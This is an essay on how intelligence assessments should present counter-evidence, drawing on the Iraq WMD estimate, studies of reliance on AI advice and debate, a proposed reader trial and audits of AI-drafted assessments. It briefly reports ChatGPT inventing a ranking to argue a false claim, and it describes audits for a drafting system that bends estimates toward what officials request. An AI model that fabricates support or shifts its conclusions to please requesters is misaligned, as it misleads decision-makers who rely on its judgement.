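In his January 2003 State of the Union speech, President Bush said the British government had learned of Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa. By July the White House had conceded that the line did not belong in the speech, and reporters asked how he and Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, could have missed INR's warning. "They did not read footnotes in a 90-page document," an official replied in the White House's *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003). A week earlier Rice had called the warning a standard INR footnote, 59 pages away from the bulk of the estimate, in the White House's *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice* (2003).

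A reporter objected that the first paragraph referred readers to INR's view. The official answered that this view was mostly about the tubes, and that Africa came up only in the last sentence. The answer is self-serving, since the White House was better off if the president had missed the warning than if he had ignored it. But the excuse was plausible only because of where the warning appeared. In the excerpt the White House released, nothing next to the uranium claim on page 24 indicates that anyone disputed it.

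The official's second reason was that policymakers go by the majority opinion in an estimate, not by the footnotes. Better placement would not have fixed this, because a president who treats a dissent as outvoted could see INR's objection on the first page and still feel free to disregard it.

Bush received a one-page summary of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, written specially for him. The White House refused to give it to the Senate Intelligence Committee (UPI, 2004), but *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006) reports, based on records and sources, that it covered the Energy and State departments' position on the aluminium tubes. In the wording quoted by Mother Jones, the departments' intelligence branches believed the tubes "more likely are intended for conventional weapons". Three months later Bush still cited the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. If the reporting is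 right, a dissent in a one-page summary had no more effect on him than one on page 84. So a dissent has to be visible, but it also has to change the estimate, or a reader can treat it as somebody else's opinion.

### What the public paper left out

Congress and voters had the public paper when they debated the war. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares it line by line with the classified text. The CIA removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which made opinions read as facts. It dropped the box of confidence levels, including the agencies' low confidence in their ability to tell whether Saddam would share weapons with al-Qaeda. It also added a phrase about possible biological attacks on the US homeland, and nobody could tell the Senate committee who had inserted it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials said they took out "we"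 "purely for stylistic reasons", because the paper would speak for the whole government.

Officials began the CIA's public paper in May 2002, months before anyone asked for an estimate, and later merged the two. Some qualifications may therefore never have been in the paper, rather than being edited out. The National Security Archive, which obtained an early draft, found that every later change made the charges against Iraq stronger. Carnegie, however, lists several omissions that made the paper less alarming, including a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. Secrecy explains some of the omissions. Tenet, in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, gave security reasons for leaving out the judgements on when Saddam might use his weapons, and then declassified a few of them at Graham's request.

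The two texts also suggest which qualifications are easiest to lose. "Probably" mostly survived when it stood next to a verb, as in the forecast that Iraq "probably will have a nuclear weapon" and the judgement that Saddam "probably has stocked" chemical agents. The qualifications that were lost stood at the edge of a sentence or outside it: "we assess that", "although we have little specific information", the pointer to INR's view and the confidence box. An editor can cut any of these without rewriting what is left. One hurried document can't establish a general rule, but a drafter loses nothing by putting qualifications next to the verb.

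The classified text plainly stated that the agencies lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The public paper kept a version of this admission but blamed the gap on Baghdad's "vigorous concealment efforts", which turned missing evidence into a reason for suspicion.

### Five placements

Suppose the system has written the page the official asked for, with a headline of 68% for government direction, and must decide where to put the missing order. A reader who takes it in should lower their estimate to 41%, and a reader who misses it stays at 68%. If it goes in an annex and 30% of readers get there and fully take it in, the average estimate is .30 × 41% + .70 × 68%, or about 60%. If 90% take it in, the average falls to 44%.

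| Placement | Readers who take it in (assumed) | Average belief that the government directs the raids | Length | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the headline judgement | 100% | 41% | One clause | Someone rewrites the judgement |
| Directly after the headline | 90% | 44% | One or two sentences | Someone deletes a sentence |
| In a side box | 70% | 49% | A short paragraph | Someone copies only the main text |
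| In an annex | 30% | 60% | No limit | Someone forwards only the first page |
| Behind a link | 10% | 65% | A few words on the page | Someone prints the page, or the reader has no access |

All the reading shares are assumptions, not based on any measurement of officials. The Senate's record suggests that 30% is a high estimate for an annex. If 22 of 100 senators read that far, the average would be 62%, and if six did, it would be 66%.

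The 60% average also understates the problem, because seven in ten readers believe 68% and the other three believe 41%. If the minister would threaten retaliation at anything above 50%, putting the counter-evidence in an annex leaves a 70% chance that he does so without having seen the evidence that would have stopped him.

This changes if the headline probability is 24%, which already accounts for the missing order and the arrests. A minister who stops after one line then has the right probability, and where the counter-evidence appears affects only whether he knows the reasons behind the number. He still needs them, because he may know something the system does not. He may also distrust a bare number that disappoints the colleague who requested the assessment.

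The default should put the strongest counter-evidence in the headline sentence, the next items directly after it, and the full matrix and search record in an annex for reviewers. This fits ICD 203's call for a clear main message up front. For example, *It is unlikely (24%) that Country A's government directs the raids, because analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts* is one clear message that includes the strongest counter-evidence. Opening with the case against, or with a headline like *Country A's government may direct the raids, although some evidence suggests otherwise*, would make the counter-evidence prominent but would not meet ICD 203's requirement, because the main message would be unclear.

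A side box catches the eye of a skimming reader, but it also sets the counter-evidence apart, and a minister could take it for the view of another office. Links to the counter-evidence may work better in future. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief complains that officials read assessments on tablets with limited functions, and calls for interactive displays that convey uncertainty. But even on a better device, a reader has to choose to open a link, and the readers who most need the counter-evidence see no reason to look for it.

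Titles need the same care. The commission that later examined the intelligence on Iraq wrote in its *Case Study* that the estimate's title, which included the words "continuing programs", "foretells the conclusion". Heading a page *Country A's Direction of the Armed Group* would similarly undermine the 24% given on that page. The system already reduces each request to a neutral topic before searching and can use that topic as the title.

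### Deletion and summaries

A well-placed passage reaches the minister only if no person or program removes it on the way. The official who requested the page can delete a sentence before he forwards it. If half of all requesters do so, and 90% of readers take in the passage when it is there, only 45% of readers learn of the missing order. With a headline of 68%, the average belief across all readers is then 56%, not much better than with an annex. The agency can stop deletion inside its own systems by locking the text and printing the notice of removal described earlier, but it can't lock a paragraph that somebody retypes into an email.

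People can also separate a claim from its dissent without meaning any harm. The State of the Union speechwriters took the uranium claim from page 24 of the estimate, then looked for a source they could name in public and chose a British government paper. They left out INR's doubt, which was on page 84. A second warning was lost in a similar way. In October 2002 the CIA had asked the White House to remove a more specific version of the claim from another speech because it rested on a single source. The White House did, but the January speech still contained the general version, and the CIA cleared it.

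Language models add another step at which this can happen. A minister's office might use one to condense a dozen assessments into a page, and a second office might condense several such pages for the head of government. Each summary has to drop something, and a passage that reads like an aside is an obvious candidate. If a counter-case survives each summary 80% of the time, it survives three summaries about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). At 95% per summary, it survives all three 86% of the time. The 80% and 95% rates are also assumptions, but an agency can easily measure its own by running 100 finished assessments through whatever model its readers use and counting how many summaries keep the estimate and how many keep the strongest contrary item.

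Software can give the summarising model the headline sentence to copy word for word, then reject any summary that omits the figure or the item. This works only where the agency controls the summariser. Elsewhere, protection depends on the wording. A summary that keeps 68% but doesn't mention the missing order gives the minister the wrong answer, which is worse than one that keeps 24% and gives him the right answer without the reason for it.

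### A passage that survives copying

The evidence on length and the Iraq texts together suggest a rule for the passage on the first page:

1. It has at most two sentences and 60 words.
2. The first sentence contains both the estimate and the strongest counter-evidence.
3. Any sentence that gives a figure the agency does not hold, such as 68%, also gives the figure it does hold.
4. A pointer such as "see annex" may follow the evidence but never replace it.
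5. The passage is plain text in the body of the page, with no footnote, colour or box to lose.

For Country A, the result could be:

*It is unlikely (24%) that Country A's government directs the raids, because analysts found no order in 18 months of intercepts and border police have arrested some of the group's fighters. Without those two findings, an official's congratulations to the group, its army rifles and an informant's report would make it 68% instead of 24%.*

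That is 55 words, which a briefer could read aloud in under half a minute to a minister who prefers to listen. One can test the form by deleting either sentence and reading what remains. The first sentence alone is a sound assessment, and the second alone still includes the 24%. A draft fails this test if it states the estimate first and then gives the supporting case in a separate sentence ending in 68%, because someone could quote that sentence alone to mislead. The most natural way of writing the page, with a headline of 68% and *However, analysts found no order* beneath it, also fails, because deleting the second sentence leaves exactly the assessment the official ordered.

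The email experiment suggests that extra words lose readers, but it doesn't show that 60 words is a better limit than 40 or 80, so the exact number is a matter of judgement. Any limit also forces choices about what to include. If there are ten moderate items against a conclusion, the passage can name the strongest two and give the number of the rest. Any proposed answer to the counter-evidence belongs in the next paragraph, so that it doesn't use up the words meant for the evidence. Immaterial counter-evidence still gets its single line.

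A version for readers with lower clearance may have to omit the intercepts, but it can keep the estimate: *It is unlikely (24%) that Country A's government directs the raids, for reasons that this version omits.* By contrast, the CIA's public paper kept the judgements but removed the signs of doubt.

### Whether this is one more ritual

Many analysts will object that their products already carry too much required text that nobody reads. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says the guidelines for formatting endnotes are almost as detailed as *The Chicago Manual of Style*. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst writes that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments she wrote or edited used ICD 203's probability scale, which she found restrictive and cumbersome. She adds that the best intelligence work is often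 an email or a phone call, where nobody consults a seven-point scale. If analysts ignore a table of seven terms, they may well ignore a rule about 60-word passages, or satisfy it with the same two sentences every time.

The Iraq estimate is part of the reason for these rules. A National Intelligence University paper recounts that the estimate did not explain its confidence levels, so a reader could not know what "moderate confidence" meant. The estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted Congress to require reviews of the agencies' tradecraft in a 2004 law, and ICD 203 followed. Each requirement answered a real failure, but together they take up a good deal of space and of the reader's limited attention.

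Machine drafting weakens the objection on the writer's side. Software can apply the probability scale, count words and enforce the form with almost no effort from the analyst, whose impatience therefore matters less. The reader still has to read the required text, and machine drafting adds to that burden because it produces such text so easily. The best answer is to let the counter-case replace other required text. A good counter-case largely meets three of the tradecraft standards in ODNI's *Objectivity*, those on explaining uncertainty, analysing alternatives and arguing clearly. A page with the 55 words above does not also need *Reporting on the group is incomplete* or *Other explanations remain possible*, and the system should delete such sentences when it adds the passage.

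## Testing whether the default improves judgement

These rules for weighing, wording and placing a counter-case don't seem to have been tried on officials who read assessments. An agency that adopts the default should therefore test it, and decide beforehand what would count as success.

The default should count as a success if it moves readers' beliefs closer to what all the evidence supports. Based on the whole file on Country A, the probability that the government directs the raids is 24%. A reader who ends up at 30% is 6 points out, and one who stays at 68% is 44 points out. A reader who drops to zero because of the missing order is 24 points out, so the measure also penalises overreaction. The agency should calculate each reader's error before averaging. If half the readers answered 0% and half answered 48%, their average answer would be exactly right although each reader was 24 points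 out.

Asking readers whether the page was fair doesn't measure whether it improved their judgement. They may well rate the version that explains away the missing order by suggesting couriers as the fairest, because it raises a strong objection and answers it, yet it leaves them at 68%. A trial should include the fairness question but report the results separately. A version that earns higher fairness ratings without changing readers' beliefs only helps the agency appear fair.

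### AI advice with opposing arguments

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. An argument against an AI's answer should reduce over-reliance, but it may also increase under-reliance.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found both effects when people judged whether factual claims were true. Some had no help, while others read ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, its arguments for both sides, or passages from Wikipedia.

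| What people read | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |

Compared with a single explanation, arguments for both sides raised readers' accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 when it was right. Showing both arguments therefore raises overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT's explanations were right about 80% of the time when the passages held all the necessary evidence and about 68% of the time when they did not, so the second argument probably lowered overall accuracy here. One reason was that ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. When asked to support a false claim about a baseball manager's place in the all-time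 rankings, it invented the ranking. Readers did about as well with the passages as with the two arguments, but they took two and a half minutes to check a claim with the passages, compared with one minute with a single explanation. This mildly supports a counter-case that quotes the evidence instead of arguing.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These people moved less towards the model's answer. Someone who began 50% confident in that answer would have ended at about 74% after reading both arguments, and at about 83% otherwise. They were also more accurate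 on the questions the model got wrong, although this result came from an exploratory analysis.

The arguments did not reliably improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them, 69% without them and 75% for the model alone. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, with an average squared error (the Brier score) of .376 against .329. There was no reliable evidence that the arguments weakened trust more when the model was wrong than when it was right. They seem to have made people doubt the model in general, without helping them recognise when it was wrong.

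In two studies, debates between AI systems appeared to help people more than a single AI adviser did. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the same 68 people tried both, and their accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after debates but slipped from 61% to 60% after sessions with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, against 23% of single-adviser sessions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with little-known scientific and technological topics. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to begin with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51%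 to 49%, not a reliable change, after a session with a single adviser. However, the debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones largely because of how often the single advisers were right. In both debate studies the adviser argued for the right answer only half the time, so people had no good reason to trust it, and little harm was done when a rival weakened their trust. The models in the 2023 experiment and in Recchia and colleagues' study were right roughly three-quarters of the time, so the opposing arguments reduced some justified trust as well as unjustified trust. An agency can't predict which pattern it will see unless it knows how often the conclusions that officials request are sound. Participants in these studies also had no guidance on how much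 weight to give each argument, which a revised estimate would provide.

A newer experiment suggests that people are better at accepting good advice than at catching bad advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) picked 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini was least sure, and showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about what the model scored alone. They gained 17 points when the model's suggestions were right, but only a statistically insignificant 5 points when they were wrong. Explanations that support a single answer don't seem to help people catch bad advice either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when its prediction was wrong, and accuracy barely changed.

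### Evidence against attaching it every time

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested a similar choice, between always showing a counter-case and showing it selectively. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, 30 cases each, with advice from a simulated AI. After each case they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. Some people always saw one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong, some saw them only after reporting high trust, and some never saw them.

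When trust was high, the selective version cut over-reliance by 10–23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8–20%. The permanent version helped less. When the AI overstated its confidence, people with high trust did worse with constant objections than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop examining objections that always appear.

This is the most direct experimental evidence against the default, and it should worry anyone who plans to attach a paragraph of counter-evidence to every assessment. It is less damaging to a default that varies the length of the counter-evidence. The objections in the experiment were hedged remarks that the answer could be wrong, and they looked much the same whether the AI was right or not. They were closer to caveats than to evidence like 18 months of intercepts without an order. An agency also could not easily copy the selective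 version, which depends on knowing how much the reader trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust accurately enough from people's behaviour, and a minister is unlikely to rate his trust after every page. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each. But the possibility that readers get used to counter-cases is serious enough that a trial should look for it.

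Ministers often discuss assessments with colleagues, and a few researchers have tested AI devil's advocates in group discussions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) summarises earlier work by Chiang and colleagues, in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups that were predicting risks. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under some conditions, made better decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant who disagreed with the group felt less isolated because the AI had also objected. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought that if the outcome would be the same, it was better to save the effort and do without the AI. A trial therefore has to test whether attaching counter-evidence improves decisions enough to justify the extra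 effort.

### A trial on Country A

Real files seldom have a known right answer, so the trial needs an invented file. The researchers would randomly assign readers to four groups and give each group a different page about Country A. Every reader would then estimate the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the government directs the raids.

| Group | What the page contains | Belief if the reader follows the page | Distance from 24% |
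|---|---|---|---|
| No counter-case | A headline of 68%, with the congratulations, the rifles and the informant | 68% | 44 points |
| Unanswered | The same, plus the missing order | 41% to 68%, depending on whether the reader corrects the headline | 17 to 44 points |
| Answered | The same, plus the missing order and the suggestion that orders go by courier | 68% | 44 points |
| Revised estimate | The 55-word passage that begins with 24% | 24% | 0 points |

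All four groups should first read the same short background sheet, which gives the starting probabilities: out of ten comparable governments, three directed the armed group, five tolerated it and two could not control it. Without it, a reader who thinks that governments nearly always direct such groups could reasonably end up above 24%, and the trial would count that starting point as an error.

If the trial used only this case, any page that made readers doubtful would score well. It therefore needs a second case in which the requested conclusion is right. This could be the official's other request, for an assessment that the armed group, not local bandits, carried out the raids. The whole file supports that conclusion at 96%, and the strongest evidence against it is the villager's report of an unusual dialect. The researchers would write the same four versions and measure how far readers'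 estimates are from 96%.

Suppose a reader takes 25 points off the headline figure whenever a page mentions contrary evidence, however weak. In the first case he moves from 68% to 43%, which is 25 points closer to the right answer. In the second he moves from 97% to 72%, which is 23 points further away. His average gain is one point, so indiscriminate doubt earns almost no credit in the trial. The trial should report each case separately as well as the average. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers look separately at how people respond to correct and incorrect AI outputs.

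The number of readers depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose this is 10 points, and that readers' distances vary with a standard deviation of 25 points. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the power), the usual formula gives

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 10² ≈ 98 readers in each group.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The four groups together need about 392 readers for one case, and twice as many if different people read the second case. Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many readers, and a standard deviation of 35 instead of the assumed 25 would nearly double the number needed. A small pilot should therefore check the standard deviation first.

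These figures cover one comparison between two groups. If the agency wants to compare the revised estimate with each of the other three versions, it should divide the 5% significance threshold by three to allow for the greater chance of a false alarm, which raises the number needed to about 131 in each group. It would be wise to recruit more than this, because Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 people, recruited 507, and still found that several sizeable gains could have been due to chance.

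Few agencies could spare 392 officials. An agency could instead use members of the public to choose between wordings, then compare only the best wording with the page that has no counter-case, using about 196 officials. Each official could read both cases in random order, although the first page might affect how they read the second. Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate to avoid this kind of problem.

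Language models would be cheaper still, but the evidence suggests that they are poor substitutes for human readers. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. A trial that used models in place of ministers might therefore produce opposite results depending on the model.

Adding more readers won't fix one weakness in the design. The revised-estimate group has the right answer printed on its page, so a short distance from that answer may show only that people copy numbers. Copying is fine when the number is right, but Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' results suggest that readers would not notice a wrong one. A fifth group could test this by reading the page a failed search would produce, with a headline of 68% and the line *The search found no report that makes direction less likely.*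 If that group is surer of the government's guilt than the group with no counter-case, the agency will know from the difference how much harm the default does when the search fails.

Two other tests would be easy to add. To see whether readers get used to counter-cases, the researchers could have half of them read ten routine assessments, each with a one-line counter-case, before the page on Country A. To see whether a reply protects a wrong belief from later evidence, they could return a week later and tell everyone that analysts have found no payments from the interior ministry to the group. If readers of the courier explanation then lower their estimates less than the others do, the reply has made their wrong belief harder to correct.

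### Checks on live assessments

Once the default is in use, an auditor has no 24% to compare readers' beliefs with. An Air Force intelligence unit, in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, poses as an open research question how anyone can verify that a language model meets ICD 203's standards. An auditor can still make four checks on finished products, mostly with software:

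| Check | How to make it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of counter-cases that changed the estimate | Recalculate each estimate without the contrary items | Almost none did |
| Repeated wording | Search for identical phrases in counter-cases on unrelated subjects | The same objection turns up everywhere |
| Survival into the final version | Compare the stored draft with the text that the reader received | The estimate or the strongest item has gone, and no notice records its removal |
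| Reversed request | Compare the drafts that the system writes for opposite conclusions from one file | The estimate changes with the request |

The first check needs an expected figure. If 40% of files hold material counter-evidence and the search finds it 80% of the time, the counter-case should clearly change the estimate in about 32 of every 100 assessments. If the auditor finds only three, either the requested conclusions are unusually sound or the system is choosing easy objections. A high share doesn't guarantee quality, because a drafter that had seen the request could overstate the case in favour so that the counter-case seems to have had a large effect.

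Repeated wording is the easiest fault to find but also the easiest to disguise, since a model can rephrase the same empty objection in many ways. The auditor should therefore also compare the items that the counter-cases cite. If half of the counter-cases mention incomplete reporting without giving a report number or search record, they share a fault even if their wording differs. The standard line for a search that found nothing will naturally recur, so the software should leave it out when counting repeated wording.

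In the reversed-request test, the auditor should distinguish what Allen and Peterson call intelligence, the ability to reach a correct conclusion from data, from integrity, the ability to keep to that conclusion under pressure. Benchmarks measure almost only intelligence, so a developer's benchmark scores can't replace the test. But a system that put direction at 50% whatever the official asked for would pass on integrity and still be wrong, so the auditor should also run it on a few invented files with known answers, such as the one on Country A.

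### Grading finished assessments

US agencies already grade assessments, and the problems with their method suggest what to expect from auditors who grade counter-cases. ODNI's unpublished rating scale has marks from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) for each of ICD 203's tradecraft standards except accuracy, which has categories instead. Two raters agree on an evaluation and a third checks it. Tim van Gelder, whose research group tested the scale, reports that individual raters agreed poorly, though combining the marks of three independent raters gave reasonable agreement. The scale's results also broadly matched evaluations by the group's own experts. But he points out that nobody has an independent measure of quality to check the scale against.

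Van Gelder's other criticisms bear more closely on the default. Raters in his group's study felt that the scale encouraged box-ticking, in which a tired rater checks whether an assessment seems to meet a standard but not how well it does so. Such a rater would give good marks to a page that answers a weak objection. The standards also overlap. It is hard to argue well for an explanation without weighing its rivals, so a single good counter-case could earn marks under two standards. Adding up the marks is also a problem because it treats every standard as optional and equally important. An assessment that scored 0 for argument and 3 for everything else would get 21 out of 24. ODNI's document does not tell raters to add the marks, but van Gelder suspects that managers will want a single score.

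He suggests that looking for specific faults may be more efficient than confirming every virtue. This suits the default well, because an auditor doesn't need to decide whether a counter-case deserves a 2 or a 3. The auditor can search the files for a contrary item that would have moved the estimate more than the one attached, and if there is one, the counter-case has failed. The result still depends on the likelihoods the auditor assigns, but other people can check them.

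Two recent disputes over CIA products show what happens when graders do not answer that question in public. In July 2025 Ratcliffe declassified a CIA review of the tradecraft behind the agencies' 2017 assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 presidential election. Tompkins, in *Addressing Politicization in Intelligence*, quotes his charge that agency heads had "created a politically charged environment that triggered an atypical analytic process". The assessment's principal author, now retired, replied that no superior had interfered with the findings on Russia, and called the charge a political move to placate Trump.

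Brian O'Neill, a former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief, writes in The Contrarian that the review described a hurried process with heavy involvement by senior leaders, as well as debated judgements based on imperfect sources. He adds that it affirmed strong adherence to tradecraft and did not reject the finding of interference. A CNN report carried by KRDO similarly describes a memo that criticised the analytic work but did not directly contradict earlier intelligence.

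Both sides could be largely right. Haste and the presence of senior officials are real weaknesses, because they make analysts more likely to overlook contrary evidence or keep quiet about it. But they do not show that the conclusion was wrong, or how overconfident the analysts were. To show either, a critic has to name the evidence that the assessment missed or underrated and estimate its effect.

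In February the CIA (2026) withdrew 19 products or ordered them revised, which raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. IANS's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns*, citing The Washington Post, reports that the agency retracted 17 and recalled two for revision. Ratcliffe said the products fell short of the impartiality the CIA must uphold and did not reflect its analysts' expertise. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision, and Lyngaas quotes him complaining that he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence".

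The critics objected to who had judged the products as well as to the judgements. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), a statement from his office, Mark Warner agreed that agencies must take analytic integrity seriously but insisted that intelligence professionals should judge it. He described the members of the advisory board that had picked the products as political appointees. O'Neill argued that analysts write about what policymakers ask and what seems relevant to security, so a politically sensitive subject is not evidence of bias. He also expects analysts to learn from public withdrawals which conclusions are acceptable.

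Stimson (2026), in *CIA retracts, revises 19 past intelligence assessments deemed politically biased*, lists the subjects of the three reports the agency published: extremist radicalisation among white women, attacks on LGBT activists in the Middle East and Africa, and the pandemic's effect on access to birth control in developing countries. The agency issued them between 2015 and 2021, one under each of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. This weakens the idea that they all served one president's agenda, but analysts could have shared a bias whoever was in office.

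Cotton's complaint also differs from the agency's. An unbiased report can still contain nothing a policymaker needs, and a counter-case would not help with that. The charge of bias is easier to test. The agency could ask its critics and defenders to name the strongest evidence each report left out, then have an analyst who knows neither the author nor the complaint estimate how much that evidence would have changed the judgement. If it would have changed "likely" to "unlikely", the report was badly slanted, whatever its critics' motives. If nobody can name any omitted evidence, the agency needs another reason to withdraw the report.

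Testing whether the default improves judgement requires the reports and their source files. According to IANS, the agency will delete the withdrawn reports from its databases. It would be better to mark each report as withdrawn, give the reason, and keep the original where the Analytic Ombuds and congressional overseers can read it.
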